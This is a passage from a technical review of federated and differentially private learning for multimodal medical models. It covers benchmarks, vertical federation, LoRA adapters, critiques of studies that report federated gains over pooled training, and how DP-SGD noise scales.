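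The generated reports shared very little wording with real ones, scoring about 0.05 out of 1 on a standard measure of overlap. They also couldn't contain facts about a patient that weren't in the X-ray. Most of the recovery from 0.768 therefore probably came from giving every hospital inputs of the same form. Another repair fine-tuned the hospitals' models at the server on extra, unlabelled X-rays and reports. It reached 0.896 and 0.843, still worse than ignoring the reports.

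A federation with gaps in its data should therefore also train a model on only the kinds of data that all its members have. Otherwise, the hospitals in this experiment could have deployed the 0.768 model without knowing that a simpler one was far better.

### When no patient has both kinds of data

Sometimes one hospital has only images and another only text, with no patient in common. *Federated learning for unpaired multimodal data* (Eklund, 2026) proposes a way to train a shared model from such data. Eklund also points out that unpaired data has a privacy advantage, since each additional kind of data about the same patient makes that patient easier to identify.

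In the proposal, every hospital converts its data into a common format and trains a copy of the same network. The hospitals also share a small public "anchor" set of images, notes and other data, labelled by disease. The images and notes don't need to come from the same people. Each hospital calculates how similar its network's embeddings are for every pair of anchors and sends the resulting table to a server. The server averages the tables, and each hospital trains its network to match the average. An X-ray of pneumonia and a note about pneumonia should then end up with similar embeddings, even though no hospital had both.

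This matches data by disease rather than by patient. The network could learn that a hazy patch and a certain phrase both point to pneumonia, but it could not learn how a blood result changes the meaning of the patch, because no training example contains both. Eklund's design partly addresses this by using hospitals that have paired data as bridges.

### Contrastive training compares patients with each other

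Developers often train encoders to give matching embeddings to data from the same patient. For two kinds of data, a common training error for patient $j$ is the following, which Chen and Shu (2026), in *FM²*, use to match medical images with captions:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v_j, t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} \exp(\text{sim}(v_j, t_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $v_j$ is the image embedding, $t_j$ is the text embedding, "sim" measures their similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the error responds to that similarity. The model processes a batch of $B$ patients together, and the error is small when the image resembles its own text more than the other patients' texts.

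Contrastive training compares each patient with other patients, and in a federation those others all come from the same hospital. If that hospital treats mostly heart failure, the model gets little practice at telling heart failure from pneumonia. Averaging the hospitals' models more often can't fully solve this. Federated training is identical to pooled training if each hospital takes one step on all its data before averaging and the total error is a sum of separate errors for each patient. A contrastive error isn't such a sum, because it depends on comparisons between patients, and no hospital can compare its patients with those of another.

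Chhetri and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety explains their results on a contrastive task, in which a model had to use a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and blood results to pick out their X-ray. With three sites, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 38.1% when the sites had similar patients to about 33% when they didn't. They say accuracy fell for every algorithm, but their table has exceptions, such as FedProx with five sites, which rose from 30.3% to 34.7% in the most uneven split.

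### The Med-MMFL benchmark

Med-MMFL covers five public datasets and six algorithms: FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD, m-MOON, FedNova and CreamMFL. FedNova corrects for hospitals that take different numbers of training steps, and CreamMFL exchanges embeddings of a shared public dataset. Only the brain tumour data came divided by real hospital, into five sites. Chhetri and colleagues also divided every dataset artificially into three sites, and some into five, with one even and two uneven splits. They averaged each result over three runs.

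All scores in the table are out of 100. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The last column shows plain FedAvg on the most uneven split with the largest number of artificial sites.

| Task | Measure | Pooled | Best federated | FedAvg, most uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours on four types of MRI | Dice | 84.9 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
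| Detect findings from chest X-ray and report | AUROC | 92.4 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Retrieve X-ray from ECG and blood results | Accuracy | 41.4 | 38.1 | 31.4 |
| Answer yes/no questions on pathology images | F1 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| Answer questions on records and X-rays | F1 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 51.4 |

Chhetri and colleagues describe the gap as typically less than 1 to 1.5%, except on chest X-rays. That range fits three of the five tasks. Retrieval is also an exception, because its gap of 3.2 points is about 8% of the pooled score.

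Even these gaps understate the accuracy lost to federated training, because "best federated" means the best of 18 to 42 combinations of algorithm and split. If 42 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about two points above the average. The best combination also often uses an easy split. The 84.1 for brain tumours comes from three artificial sites with similar patients. On the real hospital split, the best score was 82.4, which makes the gap 2.5 points instead of 0.8.

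The same selection may explain why federation appeared to beat pooling on the pathology questions. 12 of the 18 federated combinations scored below the pooled model, and their average was 86.3. Chhetri and colleagues instead suggest that differences between sites help the model generalise.

The choice of algorithm matters a lot on some tasks, and a hospital can control it, unlike how the data is split. In the retrieval task, FedAvg scored between 31% and 38%, SCAFFOLD scored between 12% and 27%, and FedNova never exceeded 12%. FedProx did best in 7 of the 16 uneven settings, more than any other algorithm, though often by a small margin.

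The loss on chest X-rays is harder to explain. FedAvg scored 83.0 with three similar sites and 84.1 with three very different ones, so differences between sites can't be the main cause. Federation doesn't necessarily prevent high scores on this task either. Saha and colleagues reached the equivalent of 96 to 98 on the same source data with four federated hospitals that all had reports, though they used a different network and a subset of the images. Chhetri and colleagues chose their main training settings for the pooled models and appear to have reused them for the federated ones, which could have put the federated models at a disadvantage.

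### OmniMed-FL and its artificial patients

*OmniMed-FL* (Debnath, Saha and Misra, 2026) describes a model that uses a chest X-ray and a clinical note to sort patients into five groups, such as pneumonia and COVID-19. The paper reports that federated training kept 94% of the performance achieved with pooled data when the mix of diagnoses differed moderately between hospitals.

The 3,000 X-rays are real, but a computer program wrote the notes from templates. Each X-ray of pneumonia came with a note about an imaginary patient with pneumonia. Among cases with the same diagnosis, the details of the image are therefore unrelated to those of the note, and in principle a model could do as well by combining separate predictions from each. The experiment can't show whether federation preserves a model's ability to learn how one kind of data changes the meaning of another. X-rays for different diagnoses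 also came from different collections, so the model could partly have learned to recognise the collection.

Debnath and colleagues are open about these limits and describe their results as comparisons between training methods, not estimates of diagnostic performance. (The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 99.1%, alongside scores from an earlier dataset in which even the X-rays were artificial.)

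When the five hospitals had very different diagnoses, FedAvg's F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.662, about three quarters of the 0.871 and 0.899 reached in two sets of control runs that pooled the data. Models trained at a single hospital averaged 0.297, partly because some hospitals had almost no examples of some diagnoses. Increasing the number of hospitals from 3 to 20 changed F1 by at most 0.10, while skew in diagnoses lowered it by up to 0.27.

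SCAFFOLD scored 0.070, worse than guessing. Debnath and colleagues attribute the result to their adaptation of SCAFFOLD to AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps. SCAFFOLD's correction was designed for plain gradient steps, so it may not work in a federation that uses such an optimiser.

The study provides less evidence about fusion. Debnath and colleagues tested eight ways of combining the image and the note, with average F1 scores from 0.636 to 0.759, but declined to rank them because the scores of a single method varied so much between its two runs. In a separate comparison, the notes alone scored 0.880. Adding the X-rays raised this to 0.906 with one fusion method and lowered it to 0.813 with the study's default method. A multimodal model isn't automatically better than a model that uses only its best input, so the comparison should include single-input models too.

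### When each site holds a different part of the same patient

So far, each hospital has had its own patients, which is called horizontal federation. In **vertical federation**, the sites hold different data about the same patients. For example, a hospital might have their clinical records while two laboratories have their genetic measurements.

Kar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *BVFLMSP*, built a vertical model of cancer survival. It works as follows:

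1. Each site runs its own encoder on a patient's data and sends the embedding to a server.
2. The server, which knows how long the patients survived, combines the embeddings and predicts the risk of death in each of 30 periods.
3. It calculates how the error would change if each embedding changed, and sends each site the result for its own embedding.
4. Each site uses that result to update its encoder.

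In symbols, let $g_{ik}$ be the list of numbers that the server sends to site $k$ for patient $i$ in step 3, and let $J_{ik}$ be the matrix of slopes that describes how that patient's embedding changes with each parameter of the site's encoder. The gradient for the encoder is then

$$\sum_i J_{ik}^{\top}\, g_{ik}$$

Vertical federation uses the chain rule to compute the same gradient as pooled training would for the same network and patients. The sites don't average their encoders, so the encoders can't drift apart in the way described above. Without added noise, vertical federation should in principle be as accurate as pooled training.

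Kar and colleagues nevertheless found a loss in the concordance index, using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection covering 33 types of cancer. These are their results without noise.

| Data | Pooled | Vertical federation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical records and microRNA | 0.743 | 0.732 |
| The same plus DNA methylation | 0.752 | 0.715 |

MicroRNA and DNA methylation both help control which genes are active. Adding the third kind of data improved the pooled model by 0.009 but made the federated model worse by 0.017. Kar and colleagues attribute the loss to information being split across sites. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the chain rule, since the server receives the same embeddings that the pooled network would use internally.

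The pooled models also used a higher learning rate than the federated ones (0.005 versus 0.001). The federated model with three sites, which had the lowest score, was slow to train, so Kar and colleagues stopped it after 30 passes through the data, while all the other models had 40. Missing data can't easily explain the difference, because both versions filled in zeros for the patients without methylation data, who made up at least 23% of the total. Each score is also the highest that the model reached on validation data at any point in training, not a result on separate test patients. The study therefore doesn't show that adding a third site harms a vertical model. Training the two versions with identical settings would be a fairer test.

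Vertical federation has practical drawbacks even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. The sites must match their records for each patient, and all of them must take part whenever the model makes a prediction. The server also receives an embedding for each patient, while in horizontal federation it receives only model updates.

Real hospital networks may need both arrangements. *BlendFL* (2025) describes a network in which some patients have records and X-rays at the same hospital, some have only one of the two, and others have records at one hospital and X-rays at another. In each pass, the hospitals first train on the data they hold, and the server then matches the embeddings of patients whose data is split between hospitals.

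### Large pretrained models

Starting from a pretrained model can make up for some of what a federation lacks. In OmniMed-FL, federated training reached an F1 of 0.831 when it started from publicly available text and image encoders, but only 0.647 when it started from random parameters. However, exchanging large models generates a lot of network traffic. The OmniMed-FL model has 154 million parameters, and training it for eight rounds with 20 hospitals would involve about 184 GiB of traffic. Large language models have billions of parameters, so exchanging them in full would involve much more.

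One solution is to keep the pretrained model fixed and train a small addition to it, usually with a technique called LoRA. For a large parameter matrix $W$, LoRA trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, they contain about 65,000 numbers in total, and the hospitals exchange only those.

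Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, used such adapters to train language models with 8 billion parameters to find diseases, drugs and tests in clinical notes. The adapters cut communication by 98.5%. With two sites, the federated model had F1 scores of 0.850 and 0.866 on the two test sets, compared with 0.856 and 0.870 for pooled training. With three sites, the gaps in F1 score ranged from 0.005 to 0.037.

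The gain over single-site training was much larger. F1 for identifying relations between the items rose from 0.648 to 0.860 on one dataset. However, the 0.648 is an average over models trained at each site, including one trained without any notes from that dataset. A hospital with its own labelled notes should expect a smaller gain. Li and colleagues also tested the approach at Yale, which represented a new site with few labels. Their best federated method performed best there too, but the Yale data consisted of 291 sentences from four patients' records.

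Averaging adapters has the same problem as averaging an encoder and its fusion layer. If the server averages the $B$ tables and the $A$ tables separately, the product of the averages generally isn't the average of the products. Eklund proposes giving every hospital the same fixed $A$ and training only $B$, which makes the average exact but leaves each hospital with fewer parameters to adjust.

Hospitals can also train their own large model from scratch. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, did this with 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems. They turned each stay into a sequence of events, such as laboratory results and drug doses, and trained a network to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then used the network's summary of a patient's first 24 hours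 to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator.

FedAvg's AUROC was 0.011 to 0.024 below that of pooled training, and no better than that of training at each site alone on all its data. Pooling added only 0.013 on average, so federation could add little. The benefit went to sites with few patients, and local models became competitive at roughly 3,000 training examples. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is making one hospital's data useful to another, and that the federated algorithm matters less. The algorithm must still be suitable, since FedAdam, which adapts the size of the server's updates, lost 0.132 to 0.168.

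These records combine many clinical variables but contain no images or free text, and the language models used only text. Chen and Shu address a case closer to the multimodal problem, in which one hospital might have only retinal photographs and another only CT scans. Their model, FM², has a small sub-network, or "expert", for each type of image. The hospitals share and average these experts, and a penalty discourages the hospitals' versions from diverging. Each hospital also has a second set of experts for its local diagnoses, which it does not share.

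FM² can also use written captions to link hospitals that hold different kinds of images. A retinal photograph and a CT scan look nothing alike, but doctors describe both with some of the same words. Chen and Shu generated their captions with GPT-4o and kept them at each site. GPT-4o runs on its provider's servers, so a hospital captioning real patients' images would have to send them outside the hospital or use a model it can run itself.

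Chen and Shu report that FM² consistently outperformed other federated methods, which makes it a promising design for hospitals with different scanners and specialties. However, this comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy those hospitals would lose by not pooling their images.

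## Why do some studies report no loss, and do their results hold in real hospital networks?

Some papers report that federated or private models are more accurate than models trained on pooled data. The evidence in three of them is weak because two contain figures that contradict each other and the third reports a gain that added noise is unlikely to have caused. Nearly all comparisons with pooling come from simulations, in which researchers split a dataset they already hold into parts that stand in for hospitals. Hospitals usually federate because they can't pool their data, so real networks rarely have a pooled model for comparison.

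### A cardiac model with 99.12% accuracy

*Federated learning-based multimodal approach for early detection and personalized care* (Alasmari, AlGhamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes cardioNet+, a model that detects heart disease from heart scans, ECGs, patient records and nutrition data. Its reported accuracy is 99.12% with federated averaging and 94.87% with pooled training.

The pooled result is doubtful. Its accuracy, precision, sensitivity, specificity and F1 all match the figures the paper lists elsewhere for a plain neural network, one of the rival methods. The four-point gain may therefore come from comparing two different models, rather than two ways of training the same one. The pooled F1 of 92.87% is also impossible, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity and can't exceed both, which the paper gives as 89.43% and 88.98%.

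The data couldn't support the multimodal claim anyway, because the scans, ECGs and records come from separate public datasets of different people. OmniMed-FL's artificial notes have a similar problem. The 99.12% accuracy matches the accuracy reported for the patient records alone.

The test sets may also include people whose data was used in training. The MRI dataset has 45 cases, so a 15% test set would hold about seven. Accuracy on seven patients can only change in steps of about 14 points, so the reported 98.43% must be calculated over individual images. The ECG data also consists of single heartbeats, many from each person. Alasmari and colleagues mention no step to prevent the same person's images or heartbeats from appearing in both the training and test sets. If they split the data at random, the model could score well partly by recognising people from the training set.

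They also divided the data equally and at random among the simulated hospitals. Federated training loses little accuracy when hospitals are alike, but there is no obvious reason for it to gain four points. The paper attributes pooled training's lower score to insufficient data at a single location, but that is a weakness of local training, not of pooling. It reports significance tests for the choice of optimiser and for combining data types, but none for federated against pooled training.

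### A private model that beats its non-private version

In *Multi-modal federated learning with differential privacy for privacy-preserving healthcare AI*, Hasan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined health records with ECGs and added differential privacy to each site's updates. They report an accuracy of 94.12% and an AUROC of 0.950, better than pooled, single-input and non-private baselines.

A private multimodal model could plausibly beat single-input models because it has more information about each patient. It could also beat the non-private model, though this is more surprising because random noise contains no information about patients. Differentially private training usually includes clipping, which limits how far any one contribution can move the model and may help if a few odd records would otherwise distort it. A little noise can also stop a model from fitting chance patterns in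 a small dataset.

An experiment could separate these effects by training the model without clipping or noise, with clipping only, and with both, and repeating each version from several random starts. All versions would need the same class balancing, which accounts for part of the model's performance according to the abstract. The abstract doesn't give the privacy budget, ε. At a very large ε there is almost no noise, and the "private" model is nearly an ordinary one with clipping. The ±1.2% deviation in the abstract describes how performance varied between sites, not the uncertainty in the gain over the baselines. The headline result is therefore not enough to show that privacy protection did not reduce accuracy.

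### A patient-survey study with a built-in check

Das, Rafiei and colleagues (2026) give much more detail in *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*. They first predicted the change in knee pain after an exercise programme for 9,648 Danish patients, divided by region into five groups. They then predicted physical inactivity among 46,570 people in a European survey, divided by country into 27 groups. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in pain change that the model explains.

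| Task and model | Measure | Local | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, random forest | R² | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Pain, linear regression | R² | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Pain, linear regression, a quarter of the training data | R² | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Inactivity, random forest | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The linear regression makes it possible to check the experiment, because federation should change nothing there. Each region $k$ has a table of patient variables, $X_k$, and a list of outcomes, $y_k$. It sends two summaries to the server, which adds them up and solves for the coefficients:

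$$\beta = \Big(\sum_k X_k^{\top} X_k\Big)^{-1} \sum_k X_k^{\top} y_k$$

Pooled regression computes the same sums as federated regression, so it must give the same coefficients and R². Rounding might explain a difference between 0.34 and 0.35, but not one between 0.31 and 0.35. The federated model also kept its R² of 0.35 after supposedly losing three quarters of its training data, while the pooled model got worse. The two runs must have differed in something other than federation. The federated run may still have used the full training set.

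This doesn't prove that the random-forest comparison is wrong, but that comparison has problems of its own. For inactivity, the abstract gives AUROCs of 0.71 (federated) and 0.66 (pooled), not 0.79 and 0.76. Das and colleagues also describe test sets with equal numbers of active and inactive people. On such a set, an accuracy of 0.85 requires an F1 of at least 0.82. They report that accuracy for the pooled model with an F1 of only 0.44, so the two figures can't both come from the balanced sets.

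Das and colleagues suspect that the pooled forest overfitted, because it had higher accuracy but lower AUROC than the federated one. A different classification threshold could produce the same pattern. The usual sign of overfitting is much better performance on the training data than on new patients.

The federated forest may also have reached a higher AUROC because it had more trees, not because the data were kept apart. Each region or country trained its own forest, and the server merged them. If every country's forest was as large as the pooled one, the merged forest had 27 times as many trees. But the federated forests carried differential-privacy noise at ε = 1, a strong privacy guarantee, and the pooled forest didn't, which makes the merged forest's higher AUROC harder to explain.

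### How averaging could really help

Regularisation is anything that stops a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Averaging can do this, and random forests are the clearest example. Suppose the error of each tree has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two trees have correlation $\rho$. The average of $B$ trees then has an error variance of

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2$$

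Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The first depends on how often the trees make the same mistakes, and trees from different countries may have fewer mistakes in common because they share no training patients. In an invented example, the trees in a pooled forest have $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The federated trees are noisier because each has less data, with $\sigma^2 = 1.3$, but their correlation is only 0.3. With many trees, the federated forest has a variance of 0.39, lower than the pooled forest's 0.50, even though its individual trees are noisier.

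A different argument may be stronger for neural networks. If one hospital has many pneumonia patients and an unusual scanner, a network trained on pooled X-rays can learn to recognise the scanner and predict a higher risk for its images. During local training, every X-ray comes from the same hospital, so recognising its scanner doesn't help to tell its patients apart. Federated training could therefore push the network towards signs of the disease itself. If so, its advantage should appear mainly at new hospitals, because recognising the scanner would still help the pooled model on test patients from the original hospitals.

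Anyone who holds the pooled data can divide it by hospital, train on each part and average the results, so neither argument means that data is more useful when it is kept apart. If federation does produce a better model, the pooled baseline wasn't making the best use of its data.

Researchers can test for this by tuning the pooled model's regularisation, such as tree depth or when training stops. If that closes the gap with the federated model, ordinary regularisation explains it. They can also run the federated procedure on randomly formed groups of patients. If the gain remains, it comes from averaging in general. If it appears only when patients are grouped by their real hospitals, it has something to do with how those hospitals differ.

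### Weak baselines, easy tests and luck

*Unequal training* can produce a gain without any regularisation. A federated run with 50 rounds and five local passes per round goes through the data 250 times, so a pooled model that stops after 50 passes gets only a fifth of the training. Plotting both models' validation scores over time shows whether the pooled one was still improving. Researchers should also try the same number of settings for each model.

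When a test set is small, one model can outscore another by chance. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 16 of 200 test patients, with exactly one of them right each time. One or the other will lead by at least two percentage points about 45% of the time. A confidence interval for the difference on the same patients would show this uncertainty.

Artificial splits and shared patients are more likely to hide a loss than to create a gain. Splitting the data at random removes the differences between hospitals that make federated averaging less accurate. Patients who appear in both the training and test sets can push both models' scores so high that there is little room for a difference. Repeating the test with no patients in both sets, and with the data divided by real hospital, shows whether a loss appears.

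*Selective publication* is harder to detect from a single paper, but there is pressure for it. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed a platform developer who said that organisations often want federation to be "as good as centralized", even when they can't pool their data. A team in that position might keep tuning the federated model until it matches the centralised one, or never publish a failure. If this is common, small studies should report larger gains than big ones, because their results vary more by chance. Some unfavourable results are published, such as those of the dental X-ray study.

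### FedMAP: 25 real centres, simulated training

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*. They predicted iron deficiency from routine blood counts, using 54,446 samples from 35,315 blood donors at 25 donation centres in England. Their method, FedMAP, gives each centre its own model. Like FedProx, it penalises a local model for moving away from what the centres have learned together, but FedMAP learns the form of the penalty.

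The mean AUROC was 0.845 with local training and 0.872 with both FedMAP and pooled training. FedMAP improved on local training by 0.027 on average (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.036) and at 24 of the 25 centres. The exception already had the best local model, at 0.898. Centres with poor local models tended to gain the most, though this is partly a statistical artefact, because a centre whose local score is low by chance has more room to improve.

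Zhang and colleagues simulated the training by dividing the data of a single trial, INTERVAL, by donation centre. They installed their platform, FLA³, at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but live training from start to finish was still waiting for approvals. Dividing the data by real centres makes this a better test than a random split, but the centres belonged to one trial with one definition of iron deficiency, and the donors came from one country.

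FedMAP's exact tie with the pooled model is less convincing than its gain over local training. FedMAP adapts to each centre, while the pooled model appears to be the same for all of them. In the HIV study, fine-tuning the pooled model for each site improved one of its four predictions, so a pooled model adapted to each centre might have beaten FedMAP here. Many donors also gave more than one sample, and the paper doesn't report whether each donor's samples were kept together in either the training or the test data.

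### FLIP: live training on artificial X-rays

Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, trained a model live between a computer in the UK and one in Thailand. FLIP is a platform that lets hospitals approve a project, select patients and train a model through a web page. The X-rays were synthetic. An image generator produced 480 per site for each of five findings, such as fluid around the lung.

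The model started from Ark+, a network already trained on six public X-ray datasets. The two sites kept that network fixed and trained only a final layer, for 50 rounds. Mean AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.999 on the UK test images and from 0.966 to 1.000 on the Thai ones.

These scores don't show how accurate federated training is. Garcia-Dias and colleagues trained no pooled model, and they say that the task was easy and that their claim is about operations. They compared the federated model only with the original Ark+, so each site might have reached the same score by training the final layer without the other sites. Training only one layer also avoids the problem of averaging several layers that depend on each other.

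What the experiment does establish is that two institutions under different laws can finish a training run over the internet without either losing its connection. That is still unusual. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 107 federated studies in healthcare, of which only ten reported deployment in real clinical settings. They also point out that readers often confuse the number of hospitals that have installed a platform with the number that have trained a model on it:

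| Network or platform | Installed at | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| FeTS (brain tumours) | 71 sites on six continents | Live at 71 sites, 6,314 real cases |
| RACOON (German radiology) | 38 university hospitals | Live at 6 sites, 582 real CT scans |
| CODA (Québec) | 8 hospitals | Simulated |
| FLA³ (blood counts) | 5 institutions | Live at 2 sites; the 25-centre result is simulated |
| FLIP | 2 sites | Live at 2 sites, synthetic X-rays |

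FeTS shows that large live federations are possible. But without a pooled model, researchers can only compare the federated model with local ones, even in a large network. They have to use simulations to estimate how much accuracy is lost relative to pooled training, and these leave out several factors that could increase the loss.

### What simulations leave out

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations, and compared their concerns with the 200 most cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrated on differences between sites' data and on reducing communication. Few interviewees saw communication as a major problem. They talked more about trust, legal approval, and getting the data into a common form. Only four of the 21 worked for organisations that own data, and ten worked for platform developers, who have an interest in the problems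 that platforms solve. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but they don't measure how much the problems reduce accuracy.

**Inconsistent coding and labels.** One interviewee at a financial firm described a field called "address" in one organisation and "location" in another. That mismatch is easy to spot, but a difference in units may not be. Suppose two equally large hospitals use creatinine, a measure of kidney function, to predict risk. Hospital A records it in mg/dL, and its model learns a weight of 1. Hospital B uses µmol/L, where the same values are about 88 times larger, and its model learns a weight of 0.011. Both local models work, so B's own checks before averaging would find nothing wrong. But the averaged weight is about 0.51, so a normal result at B then adds about 45 to the risk score instead of 1.

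Rescaling each variable within each hospital would correct for different units, but not for a diagnosis code that means different things at different hospitals. Simulations built from one trial or survey mostly avoid both problems. Das and colleagues, for example, assume that the centres have already agreed on their variables and the outcome. Data can also become inconsistent across hospitals later. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) warn in a short literature review, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, that every hospital must update its own data processing correctly whenever the model's inputs change.

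**Sites that drop out.** In the earlier federated averaging example, hospitals with 3,000 and 1,000 patients returned values of 0.2 and 0.6, which averaged to 0.30. If the larger hospital is offline for that round, the new value is 0.6. An occasional absence may do little harm, because the hospital can pull the model back in the next round. A long absence shifts the model towards the remaining hospitals' patients. Hospitals may also be absent for legal reasons. FLA³ is designed to check every hospital's approval before each round and exclude any whose approval has expired. Gorkhali and Shrestha add that a federation using secure aggregation needs rules for whether to continue, wait or restart when a hospital drops out partway through a round.

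**Debugging is harder in a federation** because developers usually have restricted access to the other organisations' systems, so they can't just look at an X-ray. One of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said that hospital IT departments refused to give administrator access, so researchers would probably have to travel to some of the hospitals. Errors that produce no warning are the most dangerous. FLIP's team once fed a model sideways X-rays while developing the example applications. Every score fell, but the software reported no error. In a live network, the developers could easily have blamed the drop on differences between hospitals.

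**Slow tuning.** FLIP's run took 11.2 hours, although it trained only one layer on about 1,900 images per site. Trying 20 combinations of settings in sequence would take more than nine days. The main cause was a slow computer rather than distance. In a typical round of 746 seconds, the UK computer finished its work in 130 seconds and then waited for the one in Thailand. A federation with less time for tuning may choose worse settings than a pooled project, even if both could reach the same accuracy in principle.

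Developers can tune settings on simulated hospitals first, then run only the best ones in real hospitals. But Kuo and colleagues found that prototypes often rely on public or synthetic data, and that their developers often vary only how much data each site has and how common each label is there. Settings chosen that way may not suit hospitals that also differ in scanners, codes and patients.

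## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost?

Differential privacy can reduce a medical model's accuracy very little, or so much that the model is barely better than guessing. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained the same network on chest X-rays with and without differential privacy. Under a strict privacy budget, the network lost 5.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) if it had first been trained on other chest X-rays, and 17.8 points if it had first been trained only on ordinary photographs.

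### What the guarantee covers

Differential privacy limits how much one entry in the training data can change the result. Adding or removing an entry can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small allowance $\delta$. This factor is 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend a δ of at most 1/n for a dataset with n entries. That limit is lenient, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's record would meet the definition with δ = 1/n.

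The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as an entry. In the chest X-ray study, each entry was one image, but many patients had several. One of the datasets, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images from 30,805 people. For someone with four images, the standard conversion turns an ε of 1 per image into an ε of 4 per patient. That raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to 55, and δ increases too.

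To protect patients rather than individual images, a developer has to treat all of a patient's data as one entry, which for a multimodal model includes the X-rays, notes and blood results. A federation can go further and protect each hospital's entire contribution. With only a few hospitals, though, the noise needed to hide one hospital's contribution would probably obscure what the model learned from all of them.

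### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the model's parameters accordingly. DP-SGD changes this procedure so that no example can have much influence:

1. Draw a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability, $q$.
2. Compute a separate gradient, $g_i$, for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, the clipping norm, shrinks to that length.
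4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every parameter's total, and divide by the expected batch size, $L$.
5. Use the result to update the model.
6. Recalculate how much ε the training has spent so far, and stop when it reaches the budget.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

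where the noise multiplier, $\sigma$, sets the amount of noise relative to the clipping norm. If $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. Clipping has to come first because noise can only hide a change of known size. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most $C$.

Clipping itself also reduces accuracy because it shortens the longest gradients, which tend to come from patients the model currently gets wrong. The model then learns less from these patients, which can reduce accuracy most for small groups of unusual patients.

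The running account in step 6 depends on $q$, $\sigma$ and the number of steps. It does not depend on the patients' data, so a developer can work out in advance how much noise a planned training run needs. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that if the developer later chooses the model from an earlier pass as the best, the guarantee is still the one for the whole run, because the choice came after training had ended.

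DP-SGD also made each pass through the data take about twice as long in the chest X-ray experiments. It cannot be used with batch normalisation, a common network component that mixes information between the examples in a batch.

### Why large models need so much data

Take a network with 10 million parameters, a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. The noise in that average has a typical length of

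$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{L}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. With a batch size of 64, this is 3,162/64, or about 49. With a batch size of 4,096, it is 0.77.

The noise is 49 times as large as the signal, but it is spread over 10 million directions. Its typical size along any one direction, including that of the true gradient, is only 1/64 of the signal. Training can still work if the useful gradients stay within a few directions, which is more likely in a network that has already learned something relevant. The noise in the other directions still moves the parameters at random.

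Larger batches look like an easy solution, but they spend more of the budget at each step, because each patient is more likely to be in the batch. Kar and colleagues set their noise with an approximate rule that comes from the original work on DP-SGD. For $T$ training steps and some constant $c$,

$$\sigma \approx c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T \ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

By this rule, increasing the batch size from 64 to 4,096 examples multiplies ε by 64 if the noise multiplier and the number of steps stay the same. If the developer instead keeps the number of passes through the data the same, training takes 1/64 as many steps, and ε rises eightfold.

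The batch size $L$ equals $q$ times the number of training examples, $N$. Substituting the rule into the formula for the noise gives

$$\text{noise} \approx c\,C\,\frac{\sqrt{d\,T \ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon N}$$

The batch size has cancelled out. This is only a rough guide, and when the noise multiplier is small, larger batches help more than it suggests. But it does show what a developer can change for a given ε:

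- **More patients.** Doubling $N$ halves the noise. In the chest X-ray study, the smallest dataset had 12,000 training images and needed a noise multiplier of 2.91 for the strictest budget. The largest had 137,902 and needed 1.06.
- **Pretraining.** A network that already recognises the relevant patterns needs fewer steps and smaller changes.
- **Fewer trained parameters.** Fixing most of the network reduces $d$. The chest X-ray network has 49.5 million parameters, and on one of the datasets (CheXpert) the noise had a length of about 247, against a signal of at most 4. With the same settings, the noise would be about 52 for the 2.2 million parameters of a LoRA version, and about 2 for the 3,845 parameters of the final layer.

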